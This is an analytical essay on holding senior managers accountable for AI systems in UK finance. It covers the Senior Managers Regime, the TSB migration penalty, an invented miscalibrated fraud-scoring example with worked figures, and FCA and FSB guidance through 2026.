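Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short compared with how long disputes take. OQ complained to the German regulator about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years before the government accepted in court that an averaged debt was unlawful. If a company deletes its logs after six months, both it and the person suing it may lack evidence when the case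 reaches a judge.

Automatic logs record what the system did, but may not record why a person agreed. Written reasons show this only if the reviewer wrote them herself at the time. Staff can paste in standard text, as they did at one Dutch bank. Software can also now draft a fluent, specific reason for any decision, and a reviewer could approve it without having thought of it herself. Comparing reasons across many cases will expose pasted text, but is less likely to expose text that a language model has varied from case to case. Interviewing a reviewer about a few recent cases is a better check.

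In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American government agencies keep a fuller record of each AI system, in a dossier that documents its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer more readily to agencies that had audited their systems properly. If 300 disputed decisions came from the same faulty version, an appeal court could learn this from the dossier but not from 300 separate files. The dossier will be misleading if the agency chooses easy tests, so someone else needs to set the audit standards.

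Caputo also distinguishes two things outsiders need to know: the reasons for a decision and the official or institution responsible for it. Many records give the reasons without identifying who is responsible.

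## Naming the person who answers: the UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires a bank to tell its regulators, before anything goes wrong, which executive is responsible for each main part of its business. The regulators can penalise that executive personally if she fails to take reasonable care in running it.

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers could often avoid blame because committees had made the decisions. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. The FCA enforces it together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial safety of banks and insurers.

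### How the regime works

A regulator must approve a person before she takes up a senior role such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chief operating officer. The firm submits a statement of her responsibilities and keeps a map showing how the senior managers' responsibilities fit together. An investigator can therefore start from a document the firm wrote before the failure, whereas the Robodebt inquiries had to work out afterwards who had been responsible for what.

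To penalise a manager for a firm's failure, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the breach occurred in the part of the business she was responsible for, and that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. It can also act if she breaks its conduct rules, which require her to take reasonable steps to keep her area under effective control and compliant with regulation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the FCA's Consumer Duty requires her to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers.

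The regulator has to prove its case. The 2013 legislation would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

Regulators can censure a manager publicly, restrict or suspend her approval, ban her from the industry, or fine her any amount, and her employer is not allowed to pay the fine. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail. Customers receive nothing from a fine, so they still depend on the bank, the Ombudsman or the courts for compensation.

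### A wrongly calibrated fraud system

Suppose the invented bank has corrected its cost figures and now blocks payments with more than a 9.1% chance of being fraudulent. Its supplier then installs a new version of the scoring model whose scores are three times too high, so a payment that scores 15% has only a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The new version still ranks payments in the right order, so it passes the supplier's accuracy test, which checks only the ranking.

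Over six weeks the bank blocks 60,000 payments that the old version would have allowed. On average 5% of them are fraudulent, which makes 3,000 frauds and 57,000 legitimate payments. At £500 for each fraud and £50 for each wrong block, the result is

(3,000 × £500) − (57,000 × £50) = −£1.35 million

The chief operating officer's statement of responsibilities covers the bank's fraud systems. The FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule. Wrongly blocking payments would not prove this on its own, because even a well-run system stops some legitimate payments. But if the bank failed to notice the errors for six weeks and gave customers no quick way to release their money, it may well have breached the Consumer Duty.

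The FCA would then ask what she could reasonably have done. She could not have checked the scores against the blocked payments, whose outcomes are unknown. But before the launch her team could have picked 300 payments at random from those that only the new version would block, let them through, and refunded any victims. If those payments had an average score of 15%, accurate scores would mean about 45 frauds. The team would have found about 15. The standard deviation is

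√(300 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 6.2

so the result would be almost five standard deviations too low, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the scores had been accurate after all, the test would have let through frauds worth £22,500 and avoided £12,750 in wrong blocks, at a net cost of less than £10,000. An executive would find it hard to explain why she had skipped so cheap a test.

She would also have to explain the six weeks. If the bank normally blocks 5,000 payments a week, the new version raised this to 15,000 in the first week. If she had received a weekly count and acted on it, she could have avoided five-sixths of the loss.

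Ropes & Gray, another law firm, advises firms to keep evidence for supervisors, including a list of their AI systems, the name of the senior manager responsible for each area, test results, board minutes and repair logs. Some of this evidence would help the chief operating officer much more than the rest.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did she know the system was hers? | A statement of responsibilities that names fraud systems | An organisation chart drawn up after the complaints |
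| Did she check the new scores? | Results from the 300 payments and her decision on them | The supplier's accuracy certificate |
| Could she see the harm to customers? | Weekly counts of blocks, releases and complaints | The total value of fraud stopped |
| Did she act on warnings? | A dated record of what staff told her and what she ordered | Minutes noting that a committee "discussed" the problem |
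| Could she reverse the change? | A rehearsed return to the old version | A written plan that nobody had tried |

### TSB and the supplier's letter

The best guide to how regulators treat a supplier's certificate is the failed IT migration at the British bank TSB, which did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved from the computer system of its former owner, Lloyds, to one built by subsidiaries of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data transferred correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

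The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier, SABIS, a Sabadell business.

According to the PRA's final notice, TSB's risk register listed Abarca as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability and "poor customer outcomes". He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before he joined TSB.

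SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no contract for this work. Seventeen days before the migration, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the new system was ready. The PRA found that parts of the letter described good intentions and expectations rather than completed work. Some tests were unfinished, and the statements from SABIS's most important subcontractors contained caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those statements critically.

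He assured the board in a single paragraph that TSB could rely on the letter. The memorandum recommending the migration ran to 972 pages, but neither it nor any other board paper included the letter, so the directors could not judge its wording for themselves.

TSB had warning signs from failures in services it had already moved, including mobile banking and cash machines. In October 2017, Abarca helped to write a report that traced some of these failures to defects that testing had missed. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest of the migration, even though going back to the Lloyds system afterwards would be practically impossible.

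The PRA expected Abarca to ask what the letter was based on, and to ask harder questions because of SABIS's earlier problems. It did not rule out relying on a supplier. By the same standard, the invented bank's chief operating officer could rely on a certificate saying that the fraud model was "accurate" only after asking what the supplier had tested, and on whose payments.

The case also shows that the amount of paperwork is a poor measure of care. TSB's consultants produced more than 40 reports on the programme, and each executive had to answer a set of questions about readiness and store the supporting evidence. Abarca's caution in other ways was not enough either. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date, and the PRA accepted that he believed TSB would go ahead only when it was ready. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was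 reasonable.

### Penalties over AI systems

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a penalty against a senior manager over an AI system. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (2025) discussed such enforcement as still to come, and early in 2026 Addleshaw Goddard described the existing cases as mainly from "a pre-AI era". In October 2026, lawyers were predicting a crackdown after the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms (Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*).

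Regulators usually keep investigations confidential, so one may already be under way without the public knowing. The line between machine learning cases and others is also unclear, because a regulator could penalise a manager for weak "systems and controls" without dwelling on whether the system used machine learning.

### The decision not to create a senior role for AI

The FCA and PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a separate senior manager for AI. In many firms the chief operating officer will be the obvious person to answer for AI because she usually runs the technology, while the chief risk officer usually oversees the controls. But Addleshaw Goddard argues that a manager in charge of lending, insurance claims or complaints is also responsible for AI that affects customers in her area, and probably could not avoid blame by saying the technology or risk department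 was responsible.

The main argument for the regulators' choice is that the head of a business decides what the software should do, knows the customers and benefits from the money it saves. If the bank had a "head of AI", she could treat wrongly blocked payments as his problem, although he might have no say over the threshold for blocking a payment or the number of staff who answer customers' calls. It would also be odd to make him responsible for a fraud model that learns from data while someone else answers for a fixed rule that blocks the same payments.

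The objection is that responsibility for a failure may be split among several managers. In the invented case, the chief operating officer might have checked that the new version ran reliably. The chief risk officer might have validated the old version and not been told that the scores had changed. The head of retail banking had set the 9.1% threshold believing that each score was a true probability. Each could have a respectable defence for their own part, and the regulator might be unable to prove a case against any of them. Addleshaw Goddard raises a similar problem, in which a manager approves a tool but is not responsible for its later performance.

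A head of AI would close some of these gaps but open others, because he would still have to divide the work with the managers who use the software. A more precise division of duties would probably help more. EthicAI, which sells assurance of AI systems, proposes in its *Response to Consultation* that firms name an accountable role for each class of action an AI agent can take, so that staff can find out within minutes who owns it. The invented bank could name one owner for blocking payments and another for freezing accounts. Each would have to approve any change to the model, the threshold or the meaning of the score. Firms can already record this in their responsibilities maps under the regime, but EthicAI was advising an international body, and its proposal does not bind British firms.

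### The debate over guidance in 2026

The regulators also declined to write special rules for AI. The FCA told the Treasury Committee in late 2025 that it would rely on existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime (BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*). The committee reported in January 2026 that the regulators were "not doing enough" and criticised their "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance a senior manager needs about AI that could harm customers.

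A week later the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance under one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills. His report came out on 6 July. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no firm told the review that the accountability model should change, but many were considering how to keep complying as their use of AI evolved. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can show they have taken reasonable steps as systems become more autonomous.

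The lack of opposition is only modest evidence that the model works. Firms already know the regime and have seen few penalties under it, so they may prefer it to an unfamiliar replacement. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, credited reliance on the regime and the Consumer Duty with helping the regulator keep pace with change (International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*).

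The FCA published its findings on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and the programmes in which it lets firms test AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the three main subjects as customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A media alert relayed in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). The PRA had faulted Abarca for much the same thing.

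David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected that the findings reveal little about what regulators expect (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Latham & Watkins found them more useful and advised firms to compare each of their AI systems with the examples. The two views are compatible, because an example of good practice can give the invented bank's chief operating officer a sensible idea, such as testing a model on live payments, but leave her unsure whether 300 payments are enough or whether she would be at fault for doing less.

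Firms disagree about how much detail they want. Before the Mills Review reported, some members of an industry body favoured non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems supported by evidence (TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*). A detailed checklist would protect managers who followed it, but it could also go out of date quickly and encourage them to stop thinking once they had completed it. But it is unfair to fine someone under a standard she could not reasonably have worked out in advance.

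On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions on its own instead of answering one question at a time. The FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Managers therefore cannot blame the agent, but the reminder does not specify how much checking they must do before they let it act.

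### Human approval and overall accountability

Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have questioned whether a human approver is a good safeguard for AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports their suggestion that retaining overall accountability matters more.

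The FSB's draft advice on AI, on which EthicAI was commenting, contains a likely reason for their doubts. The FSB says oversight must not be a "tick-the-box" exercise, and asks firms to check whether reviewers are effective, reward them for thorough work, and look for signs of rubber-stamping in how often they overrule the software. EthicAI supports this but complains that the draft gives firms no test for telling real oversight from nominal. It argues that a badly designed oversight role can make both the person and the software perform worse while giving an appearance of control.

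The invented case supports the officials' view. Analysts would need 5,000 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 60,000 extra blocks, and they would probably still miss the fault because, like discrimination, it can be seen only by looking across many cases. The chief operating officer has the authority to order a comparison of scores with outcomes and to change the threshold.

But the executive's accountability does not help an individual customer in time. If the software blocks the nurse's deposit, fining the executive five years later will not get the nurse her flat. She needs an employee who can look at her evidence and release the payment the same day. Such a review after a complaint is a separate safeguard from approval before a block, and the officials' doubts are much stronger about prior approval.

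British data protection law may push banks towards that arrangement. EthicAI describes March 2026 draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Under the draft, human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and information to change the outcome reviews every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks do not qualify. A bank that cannot review every block to this standard would have to treat its significant decisions as fully automated and provide the safeguards the law requires for them, including human intervention when a customer asks for it.

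### Systems that managers cannot understand

One objection to the regime is that it punishes executives for software that nobody could expect them to understand. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools. A supplier may also refuse to reveal how its model works, which would prevent even an expert adviser from inspecting it.

To illustrate the problem, Addleshaw Goddard describes a manager who introduces an AI tool after a successful pilot. Advisers have warned her that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the precautions are imperfect. The average time to deal with a customer's case falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that she is not "personally culpable", a test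 in the FCA's guidance, but considers the matter arguable under the present rules.

The example leaves out how long the failures continued. If the tool handled 2,000 cases a week, it would seriously harm 100 customers in the first week and 5,200 in a year. The manager knew such failures were possible, so reasonable steps would include looking for them and having a way to stop the tool and compensate people. If she did this and halted the tool after a week, she should have a good defence. Her defence would be much weaker if she watched only the average processing time. She would not need to understand the model's internal calculations in either case.

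The TSB case fits this reading. The PRA fined Abarca for accepting a letter without enough investigation, not for failing to predict the configuration, capacity and coding faults that were the immediate technical problems. Similarly, the 300-payment test in the invented case compares the model's scores with results and requires no access to the model's code. If a supplier would not allow even this test, the executive could limit the tool to actions the bank can easily reverse, or refuse to buy it.

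The objection is still partly valid in two situations. A fault may be so rare that no sensible test would find it before it did serious damage. Investigators, who know which warning turned out to matter, may also underestimate how ordinary it looked among hundreds of others. In both situations, a regulator should judge the manager's decisions by what she could have learned at the time.

Unlike the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, a senior manager can usually delay a launch, pay for tests or switch the system off. A chief executive who refuses her request for a delay should have to explain why.

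### Rare penalties and their effect on conduct

The other objection is that regulators penalise senior managers too rarely to change their behaviour. Few of the published cases concern a failure to supervise part of a business. The well-known 2018 case against the Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, for example, concerned his own attempt to identify a whistleblower.

Abarca's fine was also small beside the harm. It was about 0.17% of TSB's penalty, or less than 2p per customer, and came five years after the migration. Suppose an executive would earn an extra £40,000 by launching a system on time without testing it properly. If a fine of £81,620 were her only worry, it would deter her only if she thought she had more than a 49% chance of receiving it.

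Most executives also worry about an investigation, which can last for years, and about getting a regulator's approval for their next senior post. If a penalty would cost a manager £2 million in lost earnings and reputation, a 2% chance of it would be enough to offset the £40,000. The Mills Review sees particular value in personal accountability during a race to adopt AI, and suggests the regime could discourage firms from treating fines as "a priced risk" that they pay in exchange for growth. Unlike a bank, which can pass its fine on to shareholders, a manager has to bear her own.

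Some evidence suggests that the possibility of a penalty already affects decisions about AI. Ropes & Gray reports that some firms have held back from using third-party tools because it is unclear who answers for the tools' automated decisions. This suggests that managers take the regime into account, but it does not show that they have become more careful. Some may have rejected tools that would have served customers better than the existing process.

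The pressure on executives is also one-sided, because the FCA's financial-crime fines have punished only weak controls. A Consumer Duty penalty for careless blocking would give executives a reason to worry about wrongly blocking customers as well as missing criminals.

British regulators can fine senior managers after they leave their posts. The PRA fined Abarca more than three years after he gave up his senior role at TSB. The Australian government lacked such a sanction in practice after Robodebt, when the main penalty for agency heads who had moved on was publicity. The power to fine will influence managers who use AI only if they believe that regulators will find failures and act on them. More frequent checks could help, and the FCA plans to use AI agents in its supervision.

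Regulators could also publish anonymised accounts of investigations they closed because the manager had taken reasonable steps. A few accounts detailing what each manager tested and when she intervened would show other managers that regulators do investigate. They would also come closer to answering the Treasury Committee's question about how much assurance is enough than general examples of good practice would.
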